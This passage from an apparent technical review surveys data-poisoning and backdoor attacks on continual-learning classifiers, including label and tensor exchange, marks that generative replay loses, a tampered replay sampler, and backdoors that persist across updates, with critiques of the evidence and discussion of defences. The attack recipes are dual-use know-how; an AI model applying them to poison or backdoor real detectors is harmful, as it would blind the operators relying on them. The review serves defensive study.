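Kluss and Bunzel use the term "learning blocker" for poisoned data that stop a model from learning the current class or a later one, and "catastrophic learning" for the case where the model also forgets. Pawlak and colleagues had already measured harm to later tasks, although Kluss and Bunzel believe that nobody had studied attacks on plasticity before. In the earlier work, this harm was a side effect that the attacker could not direct, whereas Kluss and Bunzel's attacker picks a particular class to block.

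In their experiments, each update added one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 until the model had been trained on all ten. They attacked DER (dynamically expandable representation), which freezes its old feature extractors, and two replay methods, ER-ACE and iCaRL. iCaRL assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples have average features closest to the image's own.

Two of the six attacks swap data between classes. Suppose the attacker controls the update on the digit 2 and wants the model to fail later on the digit 9.

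- In **label exchange**, the attacker labels all the 2s as 9s. When the real 9s arrive, the model has already learned that a 9 looks like a 2.
- In **tensor exchange**, the attacker keeps the label 2 but replaces every image with a 9. When the real 9s arrive, the model already knows them as 2s.

Label exchange needs the future class's label, and tensor exchange needs its images.

Kluss and Bunzel tested MNIST only with iCaRL, and there label exchange lowered accuracy on the future class in all 36 combinations of poisoned and blocked digit. The largest drop was 62 percentage points with label exchange and 60 with tensor exchange. On CIFAR-10, the blocked class always came directly after the poisoned one. Label exchange lowered accuracy by up to 40 points under DER and caused strong decreases under ER-ACE and iCaRL for all but one class. Tensor exchange did not block learning under DER and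 only partly blocked it under the other two methods.

Tensor exchange increased forgetting under all three methods, by up to about 25 points. But Kluss and Bunzel measured this on the class from the poisoned update itself, whose training images the attacker had replaced. The result is therefore only weak evidence that poisoning makes a detector forget families it learned properly long before.

In both swaps the attacker changes the entire update, and Kluss and Bunzel leave smaller doses to future work. Such a large change also weakens their claim that learning blockers are hard to notice. After label exchange, the model has seen no examples under the label 2, so a handful of genuine 2s would reveal the problem. The label 9 also appears before that class is introduced. In a malware feed, this would be a batch full of samples labelled with a family that the operator has not yet added. Even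 the software library that Kluss and Bunzel used sorts and checks data automatically, and they needed several attempts to get around this.

### Attraction and repulsion

The other four attacks alter images slightly, in small steps, using gradients from a copy of the model and keeping the total change within a limit. Attraction lowers the loss for another class's label, so that the model treats the images as more like that class. Repulsion raises that loss, in the hope that learning the images will require a parameter change that the defence against forgetting resists.

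Each comes in two versions. In the "coincident" version, the attacker alters the images of the class they want to block, using the label of the class before it. In the "preceding" version, the attacker alters the images of one class to block the next, whose own images stay clean. This version requires advance access to the next class's data, because the attacker trains the copy on both classes.

| Attack | Images altered in the update | Effect on the class to be blocked, CIFAR-10 |
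|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | All | Large drops, up to 40 points under DER |
| Tensor exchange | All | None under DER, partial under ER-ACE and iCaRL |
| Attraction, coincident | 43–46% | Accuracy near zero under all three |
| Repulsion, coincident | 44–46% | Near zero under all three, with one exception |
| Attraction, preceding | 45–48% | Mostly failed |
| Repulsion, preceding | 46–48% | Mostly failed |

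The coincident attacks were by far the most damaging. DER, for example, reached more than 80% without the repulsion attack and almost 0% with it. Oddly, attraction and repulsion produced the same result despite having opposite aims. Perhaps the direction hardly matters, and the model fails because it learns a pattern in the altered images that clean test images lack. The blurred classes of Pawlak and colleagues failed in much the same way without any optimisation. Kluss and Bunzel report no control with random noise of the same size, which would have helped to settle this.

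The share of altered images is also puzzling. An update contained 5,000 images of one class, and the attacks altered between 2,146 and 2,397 of them on average. That would leave more than 2,600 clean images, which ought to be plenty for learning a class of photographs. In the blurring experiments, a much smaller proportion of clean images prevented most of the harm. Kluss and Bunzel do not discuss why the clean images made so little difference here. Until someone repeats the experiment, the finding that accuracy fell to near zero with only about half the images altered should count as provisional.

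The preceding attacks are the most relevant test of whether small changes can sabotage a future class, and they provided little evidence that this works. With attraction, accuracy on the next class did not change under DER. Under ER-ACE, it fell marginally in five of eight cases and rose by more than 20 points in another. Under iCaRL, it rose in five of eight. Repulsion lowered accuracy in four of eight cases under DER, raised it strongly in one, and had little consistent effect under the other two methods. Where repulsion impaired learning, accuracy fell by at most about ten points.

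The repulsion attack lowered accuracy on the altered class itself by up to 70 points. An operator with clean test samples would notice this drop immediately, so the attack would not suit someone who wants the failure to stay hidden until later. Average forgetting under this attack was negative, meaning that accuracy improved after later training. Kluss and Bunzel nevertheless list it as an attack on both stability and plasticity.

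The paper reports more than 4,480 simulations in total (the entries in its tally add up to 4,500). Half were comparison runs without an attack, and the other half were ten runs for each combination of classes, method and attack. The number is large because the experiments cover many combinations, but the evidence still comes from only two small image datasets, with the classes always in the same order.

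### Does it matter which update is poisoned?

The fixed order is a problem for the findings on timing. On MNIST, tensor exchange worked best when the attacker poisoned the first update to block a class that came much later. The 60-point drop came from poisoning the first class, digit 0, to block the last, digit 9. The attack had less effect when the two classes were close together in the sequence. Kluss and Bunzel conclude that timing is crucial and that early attacks are the most likely to succeed.

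The effect of poisoning early is hard to separate here from the effect of a long delay, since only an attack on the first update can come nine updates before its target. The effect of timing is also hard to separate from that of which digits the attacker swapped, because the digits always arrived in ascending order and some resemble each other more than others. Kluss and Bunzel acknowledge that they had no time to vary the order.

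Replay may explain the effect of delay. iCaRL stores examples from the poisoned update, so it would keep rehearsing 9s under the label 0 until the genuine 9s arrived, and a longer wait would mean more rehearsal. But iCaRL would also rehearse the false examples from label exchange, and Kluss and Bunzel found no relation between delay and damage in that case.

Pawlak and colleagues also found that poisoning the first task did the most damage. They tried the BAIT attack at each of the five task positions on CIFAR-10, and a model first trained on corrupted images struggled to learn useful patterns later. They don't consider this especially worrying, because an operator has much more control over the initial training set than over later batches. That seems right for most detectors, although an operator who starts from someone else's trained model gives up some of this control.

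For a malware detector, it is plausible that the attacker knows the future class, because the people who write family D have samples of it before anyone else. But if the detector outputs only "malicious" or "benign", swapping labels between C and D changes nothing, since both are malicious. The attacker would instead have to get early samples of D into an update labelled as benign, which gives the defenders copies of D in advance and works only if nobody recognises them as malware. Kluss and Bunzel's experiments have no benign class, so they don't show how well this would work.

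## Corrupting what a model rehearses: generated and selected examples

In Pawlak and colleagues' blurring experiments, a replay buffer of clean images stopped the damage from spreading to other tasks. If the rehearsed examples are wrong, replay instead repeats the harm at every update.

Ariffin and colleagues study an attacker who changes the labels in a stored buffer. Two other attacks disrupt rehearsal without altering stored examples. One corrupts the model that generates imitations of old data, and the other changes only which stored examples the learner rehearses.

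### Generated examples in place of old data

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, proposed a method for operators who cannot keep old data. It uses two networks: a classifier, which they call the solver, and a generator, which learns to produce inputs that resemble the training data. At update i, the solver's training minimises

L(θᵢ) = r × E[ℓ(S(x; θᵢ), y)] + (1 − r) × E[ℓ(S(x′; θᵢ), S(x′; θᵢ₋₁))]

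S(x; θ) is the output of a solver with parameters θ on input x, ℓ is the loss on one example, E denotes an average, and r is the weight on new data. The first average is over real new examples x with their labels y. The second is over inputs x′ produced by the old generator and labeled by the old solver.

The operator also trains a new generator on a mixture of real new inputs and the old generator's output, then discards the old one. By the fifth update, the images of the first task have gone through three rounds of one generator learning from another's output. If a generated image no longer resembles its class, or the old solver labels it wrongly, the next generator and solver learn the error, and the real data that could correct it are gone.

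The copying can be very accurate on simple data. Shin and colleagues trained five solvers in a row on MNIST, and each one after the first learned only from the previous solver and generator. Accuracy fell from 98.81% for the first solver to 98.56% for the fifth. Replaying random noise with the old solver's answers did not reduce forgetting, so the generated images have to resemble the old data.

Generative replay works less well on harder data. *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) shows that it can be optimal only if the generated data have exactly the distribution of the real data, and reports that it works well on MNIST but fails on larger datasets. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) found that an incremental detector of forged faces was more accurate when the generator was better. For malware, *MalCL* (Park, Ji and colleagues,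 2025) averaged 55% accuracy over 100 families learned in 11 tasks. That was well above earlier generative methods, but the model still makes many errors, which replay can pass on even without an attacker.

*When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) examines how such errors build up in federated learning, where participants may have very uneven data. If the model learns a task badly, the examples generated for that task are poor, and rehearsing them harms later performance. On CIFAR-100, uneven data lowered the final accuracy of three methods with synthetic or mixed replay from 43–45% to 28–32%, even with a large replay budget. Accuracy on new tasks also fell, so poor replay was probably not the only cause. But the later loss tended to be larger when generated features differed more from real ones. An attacker who can make the generator learn the wrong thing could cause the same kind of decline.

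### Marks that the generator loses

Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, had already attacked learners of this kind, and label flipping severely damaged generative replay in *PACOL*. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, wanted an attack that would be harder to notice. They set three aims:

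- the model should forget a task soon after moving on to the next,
- it should perform normally on the task while that task is current, and
- the poison should survive the operator's defences.

Plain label flipping did not achieve the second aim. Flipping 25% of the labels on Split MNIST reduced accuracy on the current task to below 20% from the second task onwards, which an operator would notice at once.

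Kang and colleagues put the wrong labels only on images that carry a faint mark, computed separately for each image. The classifier learns to give the wrong answer only when the mark is present, so it still classifies ordinary test images correctly. The generator that produces images for rehearsal compresses what it learns and tends to lose the mark while keeping the wrong label. At the next update, the classifier trains on unmarked images with wrong labels and starts to get the old task wrong. The technique comes from backdoor attacks, but here the attacker never has to mark a test image.

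The attack works only because the generator is imperfect. If it copied the training images exactly, the marks would survive, and the classifier would still handle unmarked images correctly. The attacker therefore needs marks that a classifier learns easily but a generator does not. A fixed white square didn't work, because the generator reproduced it about as often as it had appeared in training. Coloured shapes at random positions also survived. Marks that depended on the image worked much better. When 90% of the training images carried them, only about 40% of the generated images did.

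Kang and colleagues also put marks made for other images on some images and kept the correct labels on those images. This teaches the classifier to respond to a mark only on the image it was made for, so a defender cannot find a single mark that works on every image.

### Losses that arrive one update late

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned every task. In each one, 25% of the images had a mark and a wrong label, and another 15% had a borrowed mark and the correct label, so the attacker altered 40% of all the training data. A mark could change at most 5% of an image's pixels.

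The clearest comparison comes from a model that learned FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and then MNIST. Its accuracy on FashionMNIST was about 92% just after learning it. After the model learned MNIST, that accuracy fell to 14% without replay, 66% with clean generative replay and 17% with poisoned replay, so poisoning removed almost all the benefit of replay. With a different kind of generator, the accuracy under attack was 27%.

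On Split MNIST, the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on each new task, but its accuracy on earlier tasks fell to around 25%. On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero, the same as with no replay. The attack also increased forgetting on pixel-shuffled MNIST and on a sequence of ten tasks made from handwritten letters and digits.

Smaller doses gave conflicting results. With 15% mislabelled images and 10% with borrowed marks, accuracy on earlier Split MNIST tasks fell to about 30%. With 5% of each, it stayed above 70%. But in another experiment at the same 5% dose, accuracy fell from 90% to 35%, even though the attacker did not know the classifier's architecture. Kang and colleagues do not explain why the attacker who knew less did more damage.

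They tested one defence, a one-class SVM that discarded about 15, 25 or 35% of the generated examples as outliers. It helped a little on Split MNIST, most clearly when the discarded share was close to the share of mislabelled images. Accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50% on Split MNIST, and it fell almost to zero on Split CIFAR-10. They did not test neural cleansing, which searches for a single mark that makes a model assign every image to one class. They argue from earlier work on image-dependent marks that it would fail, so the evidence for their third aim is weaker than for the first two.

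The wrong labels may not fully explain the damage. Kang and colleagues used a classifier trained on clean MNIST to check the digits generated after the fifth task, and found that about 24% had the wrong label. But in their table the correct label is by far the most common one for every digit, so a classifier that learned the most common label for each digit would get nearly everything right. The generated images were probably also distorted in ways that made them poor training data. Kang and colleagues mention that the generator tends to turn the marks into random noise.

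### Where the labels come from

The generators in these experiments are conditional: the operator requests a label, such as 7, and the generator produces an image for it. Each task has its own generator, which the operator never retrains, so errors do not pass from one generator to the next. A corrupted generator does, however, supply bad examples at every later update. Kang and colleagues consider this setup harder to attack than a single, continually retrained generator, which could be poisoned repeatedly.

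In the original method of Shin and colleagues, by contrast, the old solver labels the generated images. After a poisoned update, the solver still classifies unmarked images correctly, so it would label most of the generated images correctly. Kang and colleagues did not test their attack with labels from the old solver. It would probably be weaker, perhaps much weaker, although distorted images could still do some harm.

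Park and colleagues use the classifier's responses to choose which generated malware samples to keep, and in one version the classifier also labels them. This might filter out some poison of this kind. But the classifier often misclassifies families it should know, so its labels are a much less reliable safeguard than they would be for handwritten digits.

### Choosing what to rehearse

Replay can increase forgetting even when every example is genuine and correctly labelled. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Replay can provably increase forgetting* for randomly selected old samples in a form of linear regression. In their experiments on a common benchmark, the result depended heavily on which samples the learner replayed.

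*Amnesia* exploits this dependence by changing which stored examples are replayed, without altering any training example. The attacker is an insider, or someone who has compromised the sampler that picks stored examples for each training step. This attacker can read the stored labels and a log of each example's loss when it was last replayed, but cannot see the new data or change the images, the labels, the model or the number of examples replayed.

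To stay inconspicuous, the attacker has to keep the mix of classes close to normal. Let p₀ be the mix of classes in the buffer, p the mix that the sampler selects, and u_c the recent average loss on class c. The attacker solves

maximise over p: Σ u_c p_c, subject to D(p, p₀) ≤ δ

Here D measures the difference between the two mixes, and the experiments set δ to 0.1. In one version, D is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares. Suppose the buffer holds ten classes in equal numbers, and each step replays 50 images, normally five per class. With δ at 0.1, the attacker can drop one class and double another. The attacker drops the class with the lowest loss, which the model still knows well. The other version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its solution reduces the share of some classes without removing any. Within each class,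 the attacker favours the examples with the highest loss.

The experiments tested four replay methods on four image datasets. Each method kept a buffer of 500 images and replayed a tenth of them at each step. Besides ER and ER-ACE, the methods were SCR, which trains the network to group images of the same class, and DER++, which also replays the model's earlier outputs. The table gives final accuracy averaged over all tasks, with backward transfer in brackets.

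| Method and dataset | No attack | Attack with KL limit | Attack with total-variation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER, CIFAR-10 | 50.4% (−55.1) | 29.3% (−82.7) | 25.1% (−88.2) |
| ER-ACE, CIFAR-10 | 65.2% (−15.2) | 34.2% (−56.9) | 32.3% (−60.3) |
| ER, CIFAR-100 | 35.2% (−57.4) | 20.3% (−72.7) | 21.8% (−73.1) |
| ER-ACE, CIFAR-100 | 44.2% (−21.3) | 23.3% (−65.6) | 21.5% (−70.1) |
| ER, Tiny ImageNet | 17.0% (−21.3) | 8.2% (−39.3) | 6.5% (−45.9) |
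| ER-ACE, Tiny ImageNet | 23.5% (−15.7) | 13.1% (−45.1) | 10.5% (−52.4) |

Across all methods and datasets, the KL version removed between about a third and just over half of final accuracy. Two other network designs did about as badly on CIFAR-100.

The table leaves out the fourth dataset, CORe50 (household objects), because its published figures cannot be right. For ER under the KL attack, the paper reports 32.5% accuracy and −84.4 backward transfer over ten tasks. By the paper's formulas, the model would need to have averaged more than 100% accuracy on the earlier tasks when it first learned them.

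The explanation of the damage also has problems. In 12 of the 16 combinations with the KL limit, and 8 of the 16 with total variation, at least 95% of batches used no more than a twentieth of the permitted difference. For total variation, a twentieth is 0.005, which is less than the 0.02 difference made by swapping one image out of 50. If these figures are right, the class mix hardly changed in most batches, and it is hard to see how that could halve the model's accuracy.

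CIFAR-100 has the opposite problem, because a batch of 50 images cannot cover 100 classes. Once the buffer holds all the classes in equal numbers, the class mix of every possible batch differs from the buffer's by at least 0.5. Even a sampler that no one had tampered with would exceed the 0.1 limit that the attack supposedly stayed within.

Testing the parts of the attack separately does not explain the forgetting. With ER-ACE on CIFAR-10, favouring high-loss examples without limiting the class mix raised accuracy from 65.2% to 68.6%. Applying the KL limit without that preference lowered it to 45.1%, although according to the formula this should have left the normal mix unchanged. Perhaps the experiments used different settings from those described, or the attacked runs differed from the clean ones in some other way. A malicious sampler can plausibly cause forgetting, but an independent replication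 is needed to establish the size of the effect and the reason for it.

### What an attacker needs for each

Kang and colleagues' attacker works from outside the operator's systems and does not need the model's parameters or its generated examples. They train their own copies of the classifier and the generator. They must also control a substantial part of each incoming batch, including the labels.

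The *Amnesia* attacker supplies no data and needs no false labels, but has to get inside the training system and stay there while the model trains. This is hard, though changing a sampler's settings may require fewer privileges than editing the data or the model. The attack also requires a stored buffer, so it does not apply to methods without replay, and nobody has tested a version for methods that replay generated examples.

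### Testing the rehearsal as well as the model

Suppose a detector that uses generative replay learns to recognize family A from a poisoned update. The operator tests it right after the update and finds 95% recall on A, because the test samples carry no marks. At the next update, the operator adds clean samples of family C, and recall on A collapses. The fault was already in the generator when the detector passed its test, although the samples of C look like the cause. Restoring the earlier detector recovers recall on A only until the next update, unless the operator also replaces the generator.

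A better test would check the examples the generator will supply for training. Shin and colleagues' experiment with five solvers in a row suggests training a new classifier only on generated examples, then testing it on trusted real samples of A. This should reveal a corrupted generator before the next update, though the operator needs a few clean samples. Kang and colleagues did not try this test.

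A simpler check compares the labels of generated examples with the answers of the detector that passed its test. If 24% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 examples will contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. But the error rate of a clean generator is not reported, so the operator would have to measure it to set a threshold. Removing mismatched examples may help even without an attacker. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) found that filtering out generated images that did not fit their class improved accuracy. People can check digits by eye, but *MalCL* generates lists of numerical features, which are much harder to judge.

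A malicious sampler weakens rehearsal during the update, so testing the model on the old classes right after the update should reveal the damage. To find the cause, the operator could count how often the learner used each stored example. A sampler that draws 50 of 500 examples at random at each step will use each one about 100 times in 1,000 steps, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. A sampler that persistently favoured certain examples would stand out in these counts, although some legitimate samplers also favour difficult examples.

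Checking the class mix of single batches is less useful. With ten equally common classes, an unbiased random draw of 50 images typically differs from the buffer by about 0.16 in total variation, which is over the limit in *Amnesia*. Over thousands of steps these random differences average out, but a steady bias against one class remains. The training process should keep the class counts itself, since a compromised sampler could falsify its own log. *Amnesia* also suggests keeping cryptographic records of each selection and taking random numbers from a public source, which would let an auditor recompute which examples the sampler should have picked.

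## Backdoors that hide marked examples of a known class

In Kang and colleagues' attack on generative replay, the marks fade and the model then misclassifies the whole class. An attacker who only wants to get their own samples past a detector would prefer an ordinary backdoor, which lets marked samples of family A through but leaves the rest detectable, so that nobody investigates. The mark could be a string that doesn't affect what a program does or, in network traffic, a pattern in packet timing.

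To plant such a backdoor, the attacker adds the mark to some examples in an update and mislabels them. These examples need not belong to A, because a detector that learns from samples of C that the mark means "benign" may apply the same rule to marked samples of A.

### A grey square in the corner

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) say in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* that they were the first to try this on a continual learner. They used EWC to train a small network on five tasks, either five versions of MNIST with differently shuffled pixels or five pairs of digits. To spoil the first task, the attacker poisoned all four later tasks, the last two, or only the last. In each poisoned task, they put a small grey square in the corner of 1% of the training images and labelled those images wrongly, always as 0 on the shuffled digits and as the lower digit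 of the pair in the other benchmark. When they poisoned only the last task, the poison was about 0.2% of all the training data.

Umer and colleagues then put the square on 10, 25 or 50% of the first task's test images and reported accuracy on the mixture. That figure depends on how many images they marked, so it doesn't directly show how well the backdoor works. If a fraction m of the test images carry the mark,

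accuracy on the mixture = (1 − m) × a_unmarked + m × a_marked

They also report a_unmarked, so a_marked can be calculated. The last column of the table is calculated this way from the tests in which half the images were marked.

| Benchmark | Poisoned tasks | Unmarked images | Half marked | Marked images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | None | 97.8% | – | – |
| Shuffled digits | 2 to 5 | 98.0% | 68.6% | 39% |
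| Shuffled digits | 4 and 5 | 98.0% | 90.4% | 83% |
| Shuffled digits | 5 | 98.1% | 91.4% | 85% |
| Digit pairs | None | 98.1% | – | – |
| Digit pairs | 2 to 5 | 98.6% | 76.1% | 54% |
| Digit pairs | 4 and 5 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 54% |
| Digit pairs | 5 | 96.4% | 75.1% | 54% |

Accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed. On the digit-pair benchmark, one poisoned task reduced accuracy on marked images almost to the level of guessing between two digits. On the shuffled-digit benchmark, the network still recognised 85% of marked images after one poisoned task, so the claim that poisoning a single task gives the attacker complete control is too strong there.

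On the digit pairs, poisoning only the last task lowered the mixed accuracy slightly more than poisoning four tasks. The difference comes from the unmarked images, which the network recognised slightly less well after the single-task attack. Accuracy on the marked images was the same in both cases. Umer and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the false labels, which are spread over more digits when the attacker poisons more tasks.

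### A fainter mark, and models that rehearse

Generative replay is harder to attack this way because the model retrains on unmarked images of the old task at every update. In their 2021 experiments, Umer and Polikar overcame this by adding marked images from the targeted task to the training data for later tasks, to counteract the replayed images. This method requires the attacker to have samples from the old task, which the attack on EWC does not.

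Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, made the mark nearly invisible and poisoned only the last task, at a rate of 1%. On MNIST, the mark was a frame around the edge of the image, brighter than the black background by 3% of the brightness range. Though faint, it covers 460 of the 784 pixels. On colour images, they blended in a frame at 1% strength.

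At test time, they marked every image of the first task except those that already belonged to the class the attacker wanted as the answer. These are some of the results:

| Method and benchmark | First task, no attack | First task, with marks |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, Rotation MNIST | 88% | 10% |
| SI, Rotation MNIST | 88% | 14% |
| Generative replay, Rotation MNIST | 95% | 11% |
| Generative replay, Split MNIST | 96% | 46% |
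| Generative replay, Split SVHN | 63% | 14% |
| Generative replay, Split CIFAR-10 | 81% | 40% |

The attack on Split MNIST was more effective than Umer and Polikar suggest when they describe the result as essentially random guessing. The 0s, which carried no mark, make up 46% of the test images in that task, so a network that gets every 0 right and calls every marked 1 a 0 scores 46%. Similarly, 0s are about 10% of the Rotation MNIST test images, so a score of 10% suggests that the network misclassified nearly every marked image. Umer and Polikar measured the attack's success rate on marked images directly for Split SVHN (98%) and Split CIFAR-10 (99%).

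Accuracy on the other four tasks, tested without marks, fell by no more than four points in these experiments.

One poisoned task therefore had a much larger effect here than in the 2020 work on shuffled digits. Digits rotated to different angles resemble each other much more than digits with shuffled pixels do, so a rule learned on the last task should carry over to the first more easily. The fainter mark probably doesn't explain the difference.

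### Forgetting, or a false rule?

Umer and colleagues call the effect both "targeted forgetting" and "false memory formation". They borrow the second term from psychology, where misinformation after an event can distort someone's memory of it, but they do not claim that networks have human psychology.

After the 2020 attacks, the network still recognised between 96% and 99% of unmarked images from the first task. It had kept what it knew about those digits and learned an extra rule that overrode this knowledge when an image was marked. "Forgetting" is therefore a misleading description of what happened inside the model, although it does describe the result on marked samples alone, which the model used to recognise and now gets wrong. (Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 paper reports how an unpoisoned model handles marked images, but such faint or small marks would probably do little harm on their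 own.)

The attack on EWC also did not target the first task during training, since all the poisoned images came from later tasks. The experimenters made the first task the target at test time by marking only its images. If they had marked images from the other tasks, the model would probably have misclassified those too. If so, one backdoor in a detector could hide marked examples of several families, including some the attacker had not thought of when planting it.

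"False memory" is a more accurate term, since the model has learned a false association. But the term also implies that what the model learned about the old class has changed, while the evidence suggests that the model has learned a rule about the mark.

Training on clean samples of class A can restore the class if the model has forgotten it, but does little against a backdoor, because the model already classifies those samples correctly and they don't contradict the rule it learned about the mark. Correctly labelled samples with the mark would contradict that rule, but the operator has to find some first.

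### Surviving later updates

The 2020 paper asserts that the model will not forget the misinformation over time. Its experiments can't show this because every attack included the last task, so no clean update followed the poison. The same is true of the 2022 attacks.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) tested this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*. They planted three existing kinds of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, then trained the network on the other four with LwF. The backdoors weakened, and in the paper's example they failed after two or three more tasks. The attacks' average success rate over the sequence was 73 to 75%.

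Guo and colleagues then designed two attacks meant to last. In the "blind" attack, the attacker never sees the data but alters the code that computes the training loss, which the operator runs on every task. In the "latent" attack, the attacker controls the training of one task, and everything afterwards is clean, including the code. Both attacks require more than submitting samples, and they suit someone who publishes a software library or a pre-trained model that others build on.

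The latent attack places the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for the current task, because later training tends to change them less. The attacker finds these neurons with the Fisher information, which EWC also uses to select the parameters it protects. In one test, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by 0.05 on average over four more tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 random ones. When the backdoor was placed in random neurons, it failed from the second task on, which is good evidence that the placement matters.

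The latent attack put a small black square on 5% of the first task's images. Its average success rates were 89 to 91% across six continual learning methods, two networks and three image benchmarks, and its lowest single result was 82%. The backdoor survived four later tasks on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, and nine on shuffled MNIST. In a text classifier that learned newsgroup topics in ten tasks, the mark was a baseball player's name, which made the classifier file hockey posts under baseball. The average success rate was 93%, falling to 85% by the tenth task.

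A detector retrained every week goes through nine updates in about two months, which is not very long. The decline in the text experiment also suggests that even these backdoors weaken eventually.

### When remembering helps the attacker

A method that protects old knowledge cannot distinguish useful associations from malicious ones. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that this applies to each family of methods. A penalty on parameter changes may preserve a backdoor, a replay buffer may feed marked examples back into training, and a frozen part of the network may keep the backdoor permanently.

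Forgetting can also help the defender. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) reports that further training on clean data lowers a backdoor's success rate while accuracy on clean inputs stays stable, and attributes this mainly to catastrophic forgetting. It then uses continual learning techniques to plant backdoors that survive such training.

It is less clear how much ordinary protection against forgetting preserves an ordinary backdoor. The three that Guo and colleagues tested first faded under LwF, probably because it preserves the old model's answers only on the new images, and those carry no marks. EWC probably protects a backdoor only weakly as well. It estimates a parameter's importance by averaging over training examples, so if a fraction q of them carry the mark,

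Iᵢ = (1 − q) × Iᵢ(unmarked) + q × Iᵢ(marked)

At q = 1%, a parameter that matters only for the mark has one hundredth of the importance it would have if every example carried the mark. But a parameter that also matters for ordinary images is strongly protected, and the latent attack hides its backdoor in such parameters.

This explanation has not been tested directly. Guo and colleagues found that parameters changed less under EWC than under a replay method, yet their attack succeeded about equally often against both. They used more neurons against replay, which may have evened out the results. They did not run the attack on a network trained without any protection, which would show how much the protection helps the attacker.

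### Looking for a mark nobody has seen

Testing on clean data cannot reveal the backdoor, however large the test set. In the 2020 experiment on shuffled digits, the poisoned network scored slightly higher on the first task than the clean network. Live data are not much better for finding the backdoor. If one in a hundred samples of family A carries the mark and the detector misses them all, recall on A falls from 95% to 94%. Operators may not notice even that drop, because they can only count the samples they eventually identify, and the detector let the marked ones through.

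Running the previous version alongside the new one is more promising, because a version that never learned the rule should still recognise marked samples of A. This fails if the backdoor came with the pre-trained model on which the detector was built.

Guo and colleagues tested two published defences against the latent attack on Split CIFAR-10. SentiNet looks for a region of the image that produces the same answer when pasted onto other images. I-BAU searches for small changes that could activate a backdoor and adjusts the model to resist them. SentiNet reduced the attack's success rate only from 90% to 89.5% and lowered accuracy by two points. I-BAU reduced the success rate to 88% and lowered accuracy by four points. The attacker had added a term to the training objective to get past each defence, so the results show that an attacker who knows the defence can beat it, but not how well the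 defence would work against an attacker who doesn't know it.

*Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024) describes a defence that aims to make the model classify marked inputs correctly, without knowing which task the attacker has targeted or what the mark looks like. The defence does not try to find the poisoned samples.

Lin and colleagues filter the data before training. Images with the same mark tend to produce similar features, so the method divides each class into two clusters and treats the tighter one as suspicious. It trains the model on the rest, then relabels some of the suspicious images with the model's predictions and adds them back to the training data. Each task has its own small network on top of a frozen, pre-trained one.

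They poisoned 5% of every task and tested three attacks, including a version of the latent one, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The success rate was at most 1.2% in all nine combinations of attack and dataset, with accuracy on clean images above 90%. Fine-tuning alone left success rates of 1.5% to 41%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a three-run test on CIFAR-100 supports the main finding. In that test, an existing kind of backdoor succeeded 27.5% of the time without the filter and 0.1% with it, and relabelling added almost nothing.

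The defence contributed less to the high accuracy. Without the filter, the same design reached 89.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 42.9% for the replay method DER++. Lin and colleagues also gave their method six passes over the data and requested only one for the others.

The filter protects against an attacker who supplies data, but one who controls the training of a task, as in the original latent attack, could switch it off. The filter also assumes that tight clusters are suspicious, which is reasonable for photographs but doubtful for malware, where one family may contain many nearly identical files produced by the same tool. Discarding these files would remove some of the clearest examples of the family. Lin and colleagues tested only images, and none of their attackers tried to spread the marked examples out.

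## An intrusion detector with a poisoned replay buffer

Most of the experiments so far used images. Ariffin and colleagues attacked a network intrusion detector by poisoning its replay buffer, the component that protects it from forgetting. They state that nobody had examined the buffer as a target in intrusion detection before. One of their two attacks made the detector useless, while the other let marked intrusions through and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

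### Eight classes in four stages

The data come from CICIDS2017, a public collection of simulated network traffic. Each record summarises a flow (the packets two machines exchange over one connection) in statistics such as its duration and the time between packets. Ariffin and colleagues used 78 features and trained the detector on eight of the dataset's 15 classes in four stages.

| Stage | Class | Training flows | Test flows |
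|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign traffic | 523,263 | 174,421 |
| 1 | DoS GoldenEye | 6,176 | 2,059 |
| 2 | DoS Hulk | 138,644 | 46,215 |
| 2 | DoS Slowhttptest | 3,299 | 1,100 |
| 3 | DoS slowloris | 3,477 | 1,159 |
| 3 | FTP-Patator | 4,763 | 1,588 |
| 4 | Heartbleed | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | SSH-Patator | 3,538 | 1,179 |

The denial-of-service (DoS) classes cover attempts to overload a web server, and the two Patator classes cover password guessing. Heartbleed exploits a software bug to read a server's memory.

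The detector is a transformer adapted to tabular data. It turns each categorical feature, such as the protocol, into a learned vector. Six layers of self-attention then update each vector based on the others. When new classes are added, the output layer gains an output for each and keeps its old weights.

After every stage, the training procedure stores a fixed percentage of each class's training flows in the replay buffer. By Ariffin and colleagues' own description, the buffer keeps the original class imbalance, though they also call it class-balanced. At 1%, it holds about 5,230 benign flows and 33 Slowhttptest flows.

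In the usual class-incremental test, benign traffic appears only in the first stage, although a real network carries it all the time. If an update contains only attacks, the new data has no benign examples for the model to compare with the new attack, so the model may start labeling benign traffic as that attack. Ariffin and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which benign traffic recurs at every stage.

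### Results without an attacker

The table gives results on all eight classes after the last stage. F1 combines a class's recall with its precision, the share of flows labeled as that class that belong to it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores, with each class weighted equally.

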